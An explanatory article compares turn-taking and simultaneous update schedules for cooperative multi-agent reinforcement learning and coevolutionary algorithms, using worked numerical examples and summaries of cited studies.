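*Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent RL via Mean-Field Subsampling* (Anand and Karmarkar, 2026) extends the guarantee to larger systems, with one coordinator and n identical local agents, of which the coordinator can observe only k at a time. The coordinator learns while the local agents' shared policy stays fixed, and then they swap roles. Each approximate best response raises a common potential, up to its estimation error, and the two policies reach an approximate Nash equilibrium. The error bound shrinks roughly as 1/√k, so observing four times as many agents roughly halves it.

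Their analysis also shows a limit to what freezing a partner can do. The coordinator's action depends on local agents that any one local agent cannot see. So even when the coordinator's policy is fixed, a local agent cannot predict what comes next from its own state and the coordinator's state alone. Anand and Karmarkar therefore had to construct a longer decision process before they could apply a standard single-learner algorithm.

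When learners update separately by best response, kinks in their fitnesses can stop them short of the joint optimum. *Learning Equilibria in Coordination Games via Minorization-Maximization* (Krishnan K.S., Le Cadre and Bušić, 2026) replaces the potential with a series of easier functions, which the learners maximise with help from a coordinating agent. The paper proves that this method reaches the potential's maximum even when the fitnesses have kinks.

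Some new systems still update agents in turn, including language-model systems such as *EviDARL* (2026) and *SWIRL* (2025). *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (2026) supports simultaneous updates instead, because its method measures every agent's step from one shared reference policy, and updating in turn would move that reference mid-iteration. The paper treats this as a limitation of its method and suggests a new reference for each turn as a possible solution. This is a good reason to update agents together when using that method, but it does not show that updating in turn loses the team's gains.

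### With separate fitnesses, one turn can undo another

The proof fails when learners have different fitnesses, because an improvement for one can be a loss for another. This is the setting of *Cooperative guidance of multiple missiles*, where each population has its own fitness function. Let the first learner score best when x = y and the second when y = x + 1:

F₁ = −(x − y)²

F₂ = −(y − x − 1)²

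No pair of numbers satisfies both conditions. If the learners start at (0, 0) and take full best responses in turn, with the second learner going first, they produce this chase:

| Update | (x, y) | F₁ | F₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 0 | −1 |
| Second learner | (0, 1) | −1 | 0 |
| First learner | (1, 1) | 0 | −1 |
| Second learner | (1, 2) | −1 | 0 |

On every turn, one learner gets a perfect score and the other loses its own. Simultaneous best responses from (0, 0) produce the same sequence, because at every step one learner is already at its target and does not move.

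From other starting points, the schedules do give different results. Joint fitness, the sum of the two scores, depends only on the gap y − x and is highest, at −0.5, when the gap is 0.5. From (0, 0.5), simultaneous best responses lead to (0.5, 1), then (1, 1.5). Both x and y keep growing forever, but the gap and joint fitness stay at their best values. If the learners update in turn, the first learner's move leads to (0.5, 0.5) and joint fitness falls to −1, so here the broken-optimum argument also holds for the team's score. Small steps remove most of this difference. With gradient steps of size 0.1, learners that take turns end up with a gap that alternates between about 0.44 and 0.56, and joint fitness stays near −0.51.

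The chase is also an exact potential game, with the potential 2y − (x − y)². Each turn in the table raises this potential by 1, so both learners are increasing the same function. But the function has no upper limit, and it is not the sum of their scores. If neither number may exceed 10, the chase stops at (10, 10), where the second learner stays one unit short of its target. If x and y are directions on a circle, the chase never ends because there is no edge to stop at.

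Changing the fitness is a better remedy than changing the schedule. If both learners train on the sum of the two scores and update in turn, the first to move sets the gap to 0.5, and neither can raise the sum by moving again. Simultaneous updates now fail, however. From (0, 0), each learner moves far enough to create the whole gap by itself, which takes them to (−0.5, 0.5). The gap is then 1, so both correct it and return to (0, 0).

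A small experiment suggests that the update schedule may matter little in some games with separate payoffs. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared sequential and simultaneous versions of one learning method on the prisoner's dilemma and on Chicken, a game in which each player prefers that the other give way. Both versions converged to similar solutions with two players and with four. The method includes a mediator that influences the players' incentives, so the result may not hold for learners without one.

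### What taking turns costs

When n learners update in turn, each one improves during only 1/n of the turns and is idle for the rest. In the two-number example with gradient steps of size 0.1, learners that alternate after every step need about 437 steps to bring x and y a hundred times closer to the optimum. Simultaneous learners need about 228 rounds of two steps each. The total work is similar, but with a separate machine for each learner, the simultaneous schedule finishes in about half the time.

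If ten learners each need 1,000 episodes per update, updating them in turn with fresh data takes 10,000 episodes per round, while a simultaneous update can use the same 1,000 for everyone. Wang and colleagues identify this as the main weakness of an otherwise sound scheme, and later algorithms reuse one batch across turns with a correction. Su and colleagues instead reduce the need for fresh data by having their neural-network learners store old experience, including experience with partners' earlier policies. They acknowledge that the convergence guarantee may then no longer hold, but argue that turns still help because the stored data vary less when only one policy changes at a time.

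The order of turns can determine which optimum the team reaches, as it did for the function with a diagonal kink. With separate fitnesses, it can also determine whether learning stops. *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games* (Heinrich, Jang and colleagues, 2021) draws every payoff at random and lets players take best responses one at a time. With more than two players, a fixed cyclic order reaches an equilibrium in a share of games that falls to zero as the games grow. When the next player is chosen at random each time, the share rises to one among games that have an equilibrium in which no player randomises. Players who move in a fixed order easily get stuck repeating a cycle of best responses, which a random order breaks.

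Heinrich and colleagues note that best responses cannot form such cycles in potential games, so either order reaches an equilibrium. A fixed order may even be better in these games. In Su and colleagues' small game, two fixed orders performed almost equally well and a random order did worse, possibly because it gave some agents more turns than others. A trainer can therefore start with a fixed order when agents share a fitness, but has good reason to randomise the order when their fitnesses are separate.

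**Overfitting to a frozen partner.** A learner that trains for a long time against one fixed policy may come to rely on its quirks. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, measured this in a cooperative card game where players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. The maximum score is 25. They trained a ladder of five agents in which each agent learned a best response to the one below it, and the lowest learned to play with a random partner. In one version, each agent trained for 24 hours and then froze before the next one started. In the other, all five trained together for 24 hours. Cui and colleagues repeated the training five times and then paired the top agents with fourth-level agents from other runs:

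| Training | Score with own partner | Score with partners from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| One level after another | 22.77 | 17.04 |
| All levels together | 23.47 | 23.16 |

The agents trained against frozen partners lost nearly six points when paired with unfamiliar ones. They lost all their points through misplays in about 20 per cent of those games, against 0.4 per cent with their own partners, though the rate varied widely between runs. Cui and colleagues attribute joint training's better result to the variety of play each agent met while its partner was still changing. The sequential version had five times as much training time in total, so too little training does not explain its lower score.

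In the ladder, unlike in ordinary turn-taking, the lower agent never adapts to the one above it. When teammates take turns and share a fitness, the partner adapts to the learner's quirks on its next turn, so the team's own score need not suffer. The quirks hurt performance when the policy has to work with a different partner, which may matter little for a team that will always stay together.

### How long a turn should last

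In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) train two agents to land a simulated spacecraft together, one controlling the main engine and the other the side thrusters. The agents take turns learning, switching every 20,000 steps, or about 85 episodes. The total budget is 5 million steps, twice that of the study's single learners, so that each agent still gets 2.5 million steps of its own over 125 turns.

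Simmons and colleagues reject turns much shorter than 20,000 steps because the random starting positions of a few episodes could dominate an update, and the partner would soon change again. They reject much longer turns because an agent that fully converges against a frozen partner may become brittle and forget what it learned earlier. Each agent also trains in its own copy of the environment, so a change of turn never cuts an episode short. The reasons are sensible, but Simmons and colleagues did not compare turn lengths, so 20,000 steps is an example, not a tested optimum.

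Su and colleagues compared turns of 4,000, 8,000 and 40,000 network updates on a simulated hopping robot controlled by three agents. Short turns beat independent learning but left the agents with an inferior policy. Once turns were long enough, making them longer changed the speed of learning but not the final result. Nekoei and colleagues, whose method lets waiting agents learn slowly, got mostly similar results with switching periods from 1 to 10,000 training steps, although two food-gathering tasks did best with an intermediate period.

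The two-number example shows why long turns are slow. With gradient steps of size 0.1 and no noise, these are the approximate numbers of steps needed to bring both numbers a hundred times closer to the optimum:

| Steps per turn | Total steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 437 |
| 10 | 466 |
| 50 | 1,045 |
| 100 | 2,064 |

Turns of ten steps take little more training than turns of one. About halfway through a turn of 100 steps, the learner has closed 99 per cent of the initial distance to its target. It spends the rest of the turn refining a position that it will have to leave after its partner's next turn. Noise in real training makes very short turns less effective, so an intermediate length is a reasonable first choice.

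A trainer can adjust the turn length by evaluating the team several times within each turn. If the score stops rising well before the turn ends, the turn is too long. If the gain from a whole turn is smaller than the variation between repeated evaluations of the same policies, the turn is too short or the batches are too small. When the policy must also work with unfamiliar partners, the evaluations should include partners from other training runs, because the score with the frozen partner can keep rising while the score with other partners falls.

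## Updating all at once without overshooting

Updating learners one at a time leaves the rest idle. Updating them all at once avoids the wait but removes the guarantee that a shared fitness never falls, because each learner computes its change as if the others were fixed. The risk depends on the size of the steps. Small steps amount to ordinary gradient ascent on the joint fitness, but full best responses can overshoot the optimum or leave the learners swapping strategies forever.

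### Small steps add up to gradient ascent

Suppose n learners share a differentiable fitness F and learner i controls the number xᵢ. Let gᵢ be the slope of F in xᵢ at the old set of policies. In a simultaneous gradient step of size η, every learner applies the same rule:

new xᵢ = old xᵢ + η gᵢ

The slopes g₁, …, gₙ together form the gradient of F, so this is the same step that a single learner controlling all n numbers would take. The same is true when the learners have separate fitnesses, if F is an exact potential for them, because each learner's slope then equals the corresponding slope of F. Difference rewards meet this condition.

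Each learner's target still moves during such a step. To see why this does little harm, let dᵢ be learner i's change, and let hᵢⱼ be the rate at which learner i's slope changes as learner j moves. To second order:

F(x + d) − F(x) ≈ Σᵢ (gᵢdᵢ + ½hᵢᵢdᵢ²) + Σ_{i<j} hᵢⱼdᵢdⱼ

Each bracket is what learner i would gain by moving alone. The last sum is the interference, the part of the result that no learner took into account. With dᵢ = ηgᵢ, the leading part of the gain is ηΣgᵢ², while the interference is η²Σ_{i<j} hᵢⱼgᵢgⱼ. Halving the step halves the leading part of the gain but quarters the interference, so for a small enough step the gain exceeds the interference unless every slope is zero.

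Interference can also help. In the two-number example with c = 0.8, each learner gains 2 if it alone moves from x = y = 10 to its best response. If both move, the team gains 7.2, because each learner's move makes the other's more valuable. Simultaneous updates overshoot when learners are substitutes, because each one corrects the same shortfall in full.

The safe step size η depends on the curvature of F, meaning how fast its slope changes. If L is the largest curvature in any direction, every simultaneous step with η below 2/L raises F until the slopes reach zero. These directions include those in which several learners move together, so L can be much larger than the curvature when only one learner moves.

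The same idea carries over to reinforcement learning. A Markov potential game is a potential game with states, in which the potential tracks each learner's long-run reward. *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* (2022) analyses a scheme in which every player follows the exact gradient of its own long-run reward at the current joint policy and then adjusts the result to give valid probabilities. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* (2021) studies the natural gradient, which rescales each step according to its effect on the action probabilities. It proves that separate natural-gradient steps are equivalent to one natural-gradient step on the potential, that the potential never falls, and that the policies converge to an equilibrium if

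η < (1 − γ)³ / (27n²A²M)

Here γ is the discount factor, A is the largest number of actions any agent has, and M is a constant that depends on the game. With γ = 0.99, three agents and five actions each, the limit is about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ divided by M, and doubling the number of agents cuts it to a quarter. The theorem proves that a safe step exists, but steps this small are impractical, so a trainer has to find a usable size by trial. After each joint update, the trainer evaluates F, and if it has fallen by more than the noise, undoes the update and halves η.

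### Three learners that overcorrect

Let three learners share the fitness

F = −½(x₁² + x₂² + x₃²) − 0.8(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃)

F is strictly concave and peaks only at x₁ = x₂ = x₃ = 0, so the learners can't get stuck at an inferior optimum. Learner 1's best response is −0.8(x₂ + x₃), and the others' have the same form. At (1, 1, 1), F is −3.9 and each learner's best response is −1.6. If all three move there at once, each then faces two partners at −1.6 and moves to 2.56, then to −4.096, because every round multiplies the values by −1.6.

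If they update in turn, learner 1 moves to −1.6. Learner 2 now faces −1.6 and 1, so it moves only to 0.48, and learner 3 moves to 0.896. F rises to about −0.38. The table compares this with full simultaneous best responses and with a simultaneous schedule in which each learner goes only half-way to its best response:

| Rounds | Simultaneous, full | Simultaneous, half-way | In turn, full |
|---|---|---|---|
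| 0 | −3.90 | −3.90 | −3.90 |
| 1 | −9.98 | −0.35 | −0.38 |
| 2 | −25.56 | −0.03 | −0.19 |
| 3 | −65.43 | −0.003 | −0.10 |

The second-order formula is exact for this function, so it accounts for the whole difference. A learner that moves from 1 to −1.6 alone gains 3.38. When all three learners make this move at once, their separate gains total 10.14, but the interference is −16.22, so F falls by 6.08. If each moves only halfway, the separate gains total 7.61 and the interference is −4.06, so F rises by 3.55. With steps a tenth of the full length, the interference is only −0.16.

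The half-way schedule does better in the table than it usually would, because (1, 1, 1) is a favourable start for it. From (1, −1, 0), half-way moves shrink the numbers by only 10 per cent a round, while full simultaneous best responses shrink them by 20 per cent. From most starting points, this slow direction eventually dominates. Three half-way rounds then reduce the distance to the optimum to about 73 per cent of its previous value, and one round of three turns reduces it to about 72 per cent. If each learner had its own machine, the two schedules would take about the same time, but the half-way schedule would do three times as much computation. Moving five sevenths of the way is the best fixed fraction here, and three rounds of it reduce the distance to 63 per cent.

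If F is concave, n learners can update at once without lowering it if each moves 1/n of the way to its best response, a fraction that needs no tuning. The new point is the average of the n points they would have reached by moving alone. F is at least as high at each of those points as at the old one, and a concave function's value at the average of several points is at least the average of its values at those points, so F cannot fall. However, the steps shrink as the number of learners grows.

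### Jacobi, Gauss-Seidel and the strength of coupling

At the peak every slope is zero, which gives three linear equations:

x₁ + 0.8x₂ + 0.8x₃ = 0

0.8x₁ + x₂ + 0.8x₃ = 0

0.8x₁ + 0.8x₂ + x₃ = 0

As in the two-number example, learners who best-respond simultaneously are applying the Jacobi method to these equations, and learners who best-respond one at a time are applying Gauss-Seidel. For a strictly concave quadratic F, Gauss-Seidel always converges. Jacobi also converges if, in every equation, the learner's own coefficient is larger than the sum of the absolute values of the others. Here the learner's own coefficient is 1 and the others add up to 1.6, so convergence isn't guaranteed, and Jacobi in fact diverges.

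Whether simultaneous updates converge depends on the number of learners as well as the strength of each link. With two learners and the same coefficient of 0.8, simultaneous best responses converge because 0.8 is less than 1. Adding a third learner with the same links makes them diverge. A simultaneous schedule that works on a small team may therefore fail on a larger one with the same step size.

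The estimation example from Nekoei and colleagues, in which simultaneous updates diverged, follows the same pattern. Each agent's own coefficient is 1.5, and the other two agents' coefficients add up to 2. In the long run, each round of turns shrinks the error to about 54 per cent of its previous size.

Optimisation researchers have studied this trade-off for decades as coordinate descent, which improves one variable or block of variables at a time. *Asymptotic convergence rates for coordinate descent in polyhedral sets* (2015) models synchronous coordinate descent on the Jacobi method and cyclic coordinate descent on the Gauss-Seidel method, and notes that updating variables in random order also preserves convergence if every variable keeps being updated.

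Another option is to update only some of the variables at once. *Parallel Coordinate Descent for L1-Regularized Loss Minimization* (2011) measures how many can safely be updated together using ρ, the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix of the d variables. ρ ranges from 1, when the variables are uncorrelated and all d can be updated at once, to d, when they are perfectly correlated and must be updated one at a time. The coefficient matrix above has the same form, and its ρ is 2.6, close to the maximum of 3.

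Updating together does little harm when the coupling is weak. *Coordinate Descent Algorithms* (2015) reports nearly linear speed-ups on machines with several processor cores, even when the cores do not wait for one another. With weaker coupling, the cores can use older values without losing the speed-up. This suggests grouping learners by how strongly they interact, so that weakly linked learners update together and strongly linked ones take turns or use smaller steps.

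### When learners keep swapping

Learners can't take shorter steps when a policy is a choice between separate actions. Suppose two learners each pick A or B and share a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. If they start at (A, B), each learner's best response is to copy the other, so a simultaneous update takes them to (B, A) and the next one takes them back. They swap forever and score 0 every time, although they would have matched if only one of them had switched.

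Inertia breaks the cycle. When a learner would gain by switching, it tosses a coin and keeps its old action on heads. If the learners mismatch, then with probability one half both switch or both stay, and they still mismatch. Otherwise exactly one switches, and they stay matched from then on because neither can improve. They need two rounds on average to match, and the chance that they still mismatch after ten rounds is about one in a thousand.

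If two learners both want to switch actions and each keeps its current one with probability λ, the chance that exactly one switches is 2λ(1 − λ), which is highest at λ = ½. Larger teams need more inertia, meaning a higher λ, if only one learner is to move at a time. When ten learners all want to switch and each does so with probability ½, exactly one moves only about 1 per cent of the time. If each switches with probability one tenth, this rises to 39 per cent.

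Gradient steps on action probabilities behave differently but do not fully escape the problem. Let p and q be the two learners' probabilities of choosing A. From p = 1 and q = 0, small simultaneous steps lower p exactly as fast as they raise q, and both approach ½. At that point the team scores ½ and both slopes are zero. It is an agent-by-agent optimum, since a learner whose partner chooses A with probability ½ can score no better than ½. Any small disturbance that leaves p + q above or below 1 grows until the learners match. Updating in turn creates such a disturbance, because the second learner responds to a value of p that has already changed. With random starting policies or noisy gradients, this exact symmetry is unlikely to last.

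### Oscillation between a patient and a robot

Studies of robot-assisted rehabilitation treat the patient and the robot as learners that adapt to each other. *Human Machine Co-adaption Interface via Cooperation Markov Decision Process System* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) simulated a small case with eight states and two actions for each side. Under ordinary policy improvement, the pair alternated between two joint policies, with values of 0.210 and 0.196.

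Their remedy is a threshold: the patient's policy changes in a given state only if the change promises at least a minimum gain. If the robot's policy stays fixed, the value lost in this way is at most the threshold divided by 1 − γ. The results depended sharply on its size:

| Minimum gain (× 10⁻⁵) | Value of the final joint policy |
|---|---|
| Below 3.1 | Flips between 0.210 and 0.196 |
| 6.25 | 0.210 |
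| 8.1 | 0.207 |
| 10 | 0.187 |
| Above 10.6 | 0.180 |

The pair keeps flipping at the lowest threshold in the table and falls 14 per cent short of the best value at the highest, which is only about three and a half times as large. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a trainer will seldom know the right threshold in advance. They propose a second rule, which adds up the predicted gains over recent rounds and switches once the total passes the threshold, so that a small but persistent advantage eventually triggers a switch. In their example, this rule reached the best pair. They also suggest letting the two sides take turns updating, which would have removed the need for a threshold.

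Su, Li and colleagues (2025) state in *Human Machine Co-Adaptation Model and Its Convergence Analysis* that oscillation is more likely when the two sides update simultaneously than when they alternate. They credit this finding to their group's earlier study, *Cooperative Markov Decision Process model for human–machine co-adaptation in robot-assisted rehabilitation* (2024). The 2025 analysis covers only alternating updates, so it doesn't measure how large the difference is.

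Alternating updates do not always reach the best equilibrium. They reached it from different starting policies in 652 of 1,000 randomly generated models. In the rest, the outcome depended on the starting policy or the best equilibrium was out of reach. In 150 models, one side had a dominant policy, meaning one that was best whatever the other side did. Su, Li and colleagues prove that alternating updates reach the optimum within two rounds in such cases, provided that each side can choose well from the states it observes. Simultaneous best responses would also do so under the same conditions, because the side with the dominant policy adopts it in the first round and the other responds to it in the second. The two schedules differ only when each side's choice depends on the other's.

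### Holding policies fixed while gathering data

The examples so far assume that learners know their best responses. Real learners estimate them from play, and the estimates are unreliable if partners change while the data come in. A simultaneous schedule can avoid this by keeping all policies fixed for a batch of episodes and then updating them together.

Batch size controls how fast the environment drifts. *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* treats the number of episodes between updates, K, and their length, H, as settings for the degree of non-stationarity, with smaller values making partners change more often. A larger batch also gives each learner a less noisy gradient estimate, but allows fewer updates from the same amount of play. It does not prevent overshoot, since even exact best responses diverged in the three-learner example.

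Noise matters most when each learner must rely on the other to reach a good joint policy. Suppose two learners can cooperate for 4 each, but a learner that cooperates alone gets 0, and the safe action always pays 3. Cooperation is better only if the partner cooperates more than 75 per cent of the time. If a noisy update lowers one learner's cooperation rate from 80 to 70 per cent, the other's best response becomes the safe action, which pushes the first learner further towards the safe action too. Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026) analyse this kind of collapse in *The Price of Paranoia*. They find that learning alongside a partner can irreversibly destroy cooperation once the noise passes a critical level, even when cooperation is much better for both. Making the learners risk-averse worsens the problem, because cooperation has the more variable payoff.

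Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2023), in *Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning*, combine fixed policies with inertia. Each learner sees the state, its own actions and its own costs, but not what the others do, and it repeats four steps:

1. Hold a baseline policy fixed for a long phase. Follow it most of the time, but take a random action with a small probability ρ.
2. Update the estimated value of each action in each state throughout the phase, using a constant step size α.
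3. At the end of the phase, keep the policy if its action in every state is within a tolerance δ of the best estimate.
4. Otherwise, keep it anyway with probability λ, or switch to a policy drawn at random from those within the tolerance.

In an earlier form of the algorithm, all learners agree on when phases begin and end. During a phase, each learner faces a stationary single-learner problem, as it would when taking turns, but all of them learn from the same play. Several may still switch together at the end of a phase, which the inertia in step 4 addresses. *Asynchronous Decentralized Q-Learning in Stochastic Games*, a shorter conference version, describes inertia as a random coordination mechanism.

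The newer algorithm drops the common timetable, so a partner may change in the middle of a learner's phase. This is why α is constant. If a learner averages all its data equally, then after 1,000 samples from before the partner's change and 1,000 from after it, the old samples still have half the weight. With α = 0.08, everything learned before the change has less than 2 per cent of the weight after 50 new samples of the same action in the same state.

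Yongacoglu and colleagues prove their guarantee for weakly acyclic games, in which some sequence of best responses by one learner at a time leads from any set of deterministic policies to an equilibrium. These include teams with a shared fitness and Markov potential games with finitely many states. The theorem requires small values of α, ρ and δ, phases long enough for the chosen α, and a limit on how much longer one learner's phases may be than another's. For any ε above zero, there are then suitable settings under which the learners are at an equilibrium with probability at least 1 − ε at each sufficiently late time.

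Although the learners can all update at once, the proof relies on a sequence of single moves that occurs by chance. Inertia leaves a positive chance that everyone stays put except the learner whose move comes next on the path to equilibrium. Once the learners reach equilibrium, accurate estimates give them no reason to leave. As with taking turns, they may reach an inferior equilibrium.

The simulation used a game with two players and two states. The players do best to match in the cheap state and mismatch in the expensive one, since a mismatch there usually returns them to the cheap state. Phases lasted between 5,000 and 15,000 steps, λ was 0.2, and ρ was 0.05. Over 500 trials, the share of pairs at equilibrium rose as follows:

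| Steps | Share at equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 0 | 26.4% |
| 10,000 | 62.0% |
| 20,000 | 72.8% |
| 30,000 | 97.4% |
| 40,000 | 98.4% |

A quarter of random pairs would be at equilibrium by chance, so the algorithm accounts for most of the final figure. It did far better than the proof guarantees. With these settings, the proof's lower bound on the chance of getting from a non-equilibrium pair to an equilibrium in two rounds of updates is about 7 in a trillion.

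The main drawback is that phases must be long. A player with two actions and ρ = 0.05 tries the action outside its baseline policy about once in 40 steps, and in a given state about once in 80. Collecting 50 fresh samples of that action in one state takes roughly 4,000 steps, which is most of a short phase. This game has very few states and actions, and larger games need correspondingly more time.

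### Letting learners move at different speeds

A trainer can also reduce interference by giving learners different step sizes. Maisonhaute and colleagues trace the idea to Borkar's 1997 work on processes with two timescales, which Leslie and Collins extended in 2003 to agents ranked from slowest to fastest. A slow learner looks almost fixed to a faster partner, and the faster partner appears to have already responded whenever the slow learner updates.

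In the two-number example, suppose y learns fast and x learns slowly. Then y stays close to its best response, cx, and the slow learner approximately climbs F(x, cx) = −(1 − c²)x²/2. This function has a fixed peak at zero, so the slow learner's target no longer moves. But the team then converges only as fast as the slow learner, and the trainer has to choose which learner should be slow.

Nekoei and colleagues avoid a permanent ranking by rotating the roles. In their multi-timescale learning, one agent updates at a fast rate while all the others update at a slow one, and after a set number of training steps the fast role passes to the next agent. In the three-learner example, starting from (1, 1, 1), let the fast learner move all the way to its best response at each step while the others move a tenth of the way to theirs. The first step raises F from −3.9 to −0.37, compared with −0.52 if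 the others stayed frozen. The advantage then shrinks, with F at −0.33 after three steps, compared with −0.38 after one round in which the learners update in turn.

They tested the method on 12 cooperative tasks with two to ten agents, including simulated warehouses, food gathering and StarCraft battles. They added it to Q-learning and to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that discourages large changes in a single update. Scores run from 0 for the lowest return on a task to 1 for the highest:

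| Method | Measure over 12 tasks | Same rate for all | Fast and slow rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Mean | 0.363 | 0.404 |
| Q-learning | Median | 0.464 | 0.507 |
| PPO | Mean | 0.534 | 0.599 |
| PPO | Median | 0.578 | 0.714 |

Part of this gain may come from tuning. On most tasks the search covered seven learning rates and five switching periods, which gives 210 settings with unequal rates but only seven with equal ones. The best of 210 noisy results tends to look better than the best of seven, even if the method makes no difference. In a fairer comparison, Nekoei and colleagues gave both versions of Q-learning 50 tuning trials each, and the multi-timescale version did better on seven of ten tasks.

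They also repeated three high-variance tasks with 25 random seeds instead of five. The return rose from 0.42 to 0.48 in a food-gathering task and from 57.4 to 64.0 in a game of tag. In a warehouse task it rose from 0.124 to 0.141, with an uncertainty of about 0.016 on each figure. They call all three improvements statistically significant, but the warehouse improvement is too small, given that uncertainty, to support the claim.

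Multi-timescale learning has no convergence proof yet, and the agents must agree in advance on the learning rates and on when to pass the fast rate to the next agent. It is easy to try where a trainer already controls every learner, because the trainer can vary the slow rate alone to compare simultaneous updates, sequential updates and everything between them on its own task.

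## Co-evolving populations under each schedule

Cooperative coevolution splits one problem among several populations and scores each population's members by combining them with members of the others. Every population is a learner, so the trainer again has to choose between updating them in turn and updating them simultaneously. Because each population holds many versions of a policy at once, the trainer also has to choose which versions to combine with members of the other populations.

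### One round of cooperative coevolution

Potter and De Jong introduced the method in 1994. In outline, it works like this:

1. **Split the solution.** Divide the complete solution into parts, such as 100 numbers into ten blocks of ten, and give each part its own population of random candidates.
2. **Vary.** In one population, select parents and produce offspring by mutating or recombining them.
3. **Choose partners.** Pick one or more members from each of the other populations.
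4. **Score.** Combine each offspring with its partners into a complete solution, evaluate it, and give the result to the offspring as its individual fitness.
5. **Select.** Keep the better candidates and discard the rest.
6. **Move on.** Repeat steps 2 to 5 for the next population.

Wiegand calls one pass through steps 2 to 5 by a single population a generation, and a pass through all the populations a round. When populations update in turn, partners come from the current populations, some of which have already changed that round. In the parallel form, all populations carry out steps 2 to 5 at the same time, using partners from the previous round. Potter and De Jong's original method updated the populations in turn, and Luke and colleagues describe the parallel form as the obvious alternative.

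The two-number example with c = 0.8 shows how this changes selection. Suppose one population holds the x values 10, 9 and 8, another holds the y values 10, 8 and 6, and each starts with 10 as its chosen partner. Against y = 10, the three x values score −20, −18.5 and −18, so 8 wins. The y values then score as follows:

| y | In turn (partner x = 8) | Simultaneous (partner x = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −18 | −20 |
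| 8 | −12.8 | −18 |
| 6 | −11.6 | −20 |

If the populations update in turn, y = 6 wins and the pair scores −11.6. If they update simultaneously, y = 8 wins and the pair scores −12.8. Both schedules use six evaluations.

Luke and colleagues describe mixed, "punctuated" schedules, which evaluate the populations jointly and then let each evolve alone for some generations with the best partners from that evaluation. In *The performance effects of interaction frequency in parallel cooperative coevolution*, Lu, Menzel and colleagues varied how often parallel populations interact and found that interacting as often as possible was best overall when they ignored communication overhead. This fits the earlier examples, in which long moves against outdated partners caused most of the trouble.

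Updating populations sequentially makes it easy to give some more turns than others. Omidvar, Li and Yao argue in *Smart Use of Computational Resources Based on Contribution for Cooperative Co-evolutionary Algorithms* that dividing the computational budget equally is not necessarily best when the parts of the problem interact.

### Choosing partners

Wiegand separates the choice of partners into three decisions: how many to use, how strongly to favour good ones, and how to combine several results into one score. Trying every combination is rarely practical. With three populations of ten, each candidate has 100 possible pairs of partners, and with ten populations it has a billion possible sets of nine.

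Three cheaper rules are common in the experiments:

- **Single best.** Every candidate works with the best member of each other population from its last evaluation. One trial, meaning one evaluation of a complete solution, scores one candidate.
- **Random.** Each candidate gets partners drawn at random. Potter also tested a combination of one trial with the best partners and one with random partners.
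- **Shuffled.** The trainer shuffles every population and lines them up, so that the first members form one complete solution, the second members another, and so on.

With single-best partners, all candidates in a population face the same partners, so their scores are directly comparable, but the whole ranking can change when one of those partners changes. Random and shuffled partners make the ranking depend less on any one partner, but the scores are noisier because a good candidate may be paired with poor partners. Scoring each candidate by the best of several trials reduces the effect of poor pairings. It also counters relative overgeneralisation, the tendency to favour policies that do tolerably well with many partners.

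### When the schedules are equivalent

*Sequential versus parallel cooperative coevolutionary (1+1) EAs* (Jansen and Wiegand, 2003) compares the schedules in almost the simplest possible setting, where each population holds one candidate and produces one mutated copy per generation (hence "(1+1)"). The paper proves that the two schedules are equivalent on separable functions and shows that they can perform very differently on some non-separable ones.

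The first result holds because the partners' terms in a separable fitness are the same for a population's mutated copy and its current candidate, so they cancel when the population compares the two. If the random mutations are the same under both schedules, the populations accept the same mutations and hold the same candidates after every round.

A small example shows how much the schedules' results can differ when the parts interact. Suppose 100 populations each control a block of ten bits, and only one bit in each block, the switch, affects the score. The team scores 2 if exactly one switch is on, 1 if none is, and 0 if several are. All the switches are initially off. Each mutation copies a block and flips each bit with probability 1/10, and the population accepts the copy if it scores no worse than the original.

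If the populations update in turn, the first one to flip its switch raises the score to 2, and all the later ones reject the same change. In the parallel form, every population that flips its switch in the first round gets a score of 2 and accepts the change. On average ten populations do this, and the chance that exactly one does is about 0.03 per cent. With ten switches on, no single flip changes the score, so the populations accept flips at random and drift.

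With only two populations, the same task is almost harmless. In any round that starts with both switches off, exactly one flips with probability 0.18 and both with probability 0.01. If both flip, each population can raise the score by switching off again. Random mutation therefore acts as inertia, and larger teams again need more inertia.

A longer report, *The Cooperative Coevolutionary (1+1) EA* (Jansen and Wiegand, 2003), compares coevolution with an ordinary algorithm that evolves the whole solution at once. Separability alone gives coevolution no advantage, but coevolution can gain one by exploring more. At the usual mutation rate of one expected flip per string, the ordinary algorithm changes an average of one bit per step in a 100-bit string. If the string is split into ten blocks of ten, coevolution changes an average of ten bits per round and evaluates each block's change separately.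 *Is CC-(1+1) EA more efficient than (1+1) EA* later proved that the coevolutionary version needs a number of steps proportional to n log n on linear functions of n bits, the same growth rate as the ordinary algorithm.

Separable problems may be uncommon in practice. Duan, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative Coevolution for Non-Separable Large-Scale Black-Box Optimization*, checked a well-known collection of 43 optimisation test functions and found only one that splits into a sum over independent groups of variables. Even fitting a straight line by least squares usually means minimising a function whose variables interact. A trainer should therefore test for interactions before relying on the equivalence result.

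### Best-response curves

Popovici and De Jong (2006), in *Sequential versus Parallel Cooperative Coevolutionary Algorithms for Optimization*, extended the comparison to functions of continuous variables. They found that how update timing affects performance depends on the problem's best-response curves. For two populations, one curve gives the best x for every y and the other the best y for every x. The curves cross at the agent-by-agent optima.

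The case of full best responses shows why these curves matter. When the populations take turns, the search follows a staircase, from the current x to the best y for it, then to the best x for that y, and so on. A simultaneous search follows two such staircases at once, one from the starting x and one from the starting y, and neither affects the other.

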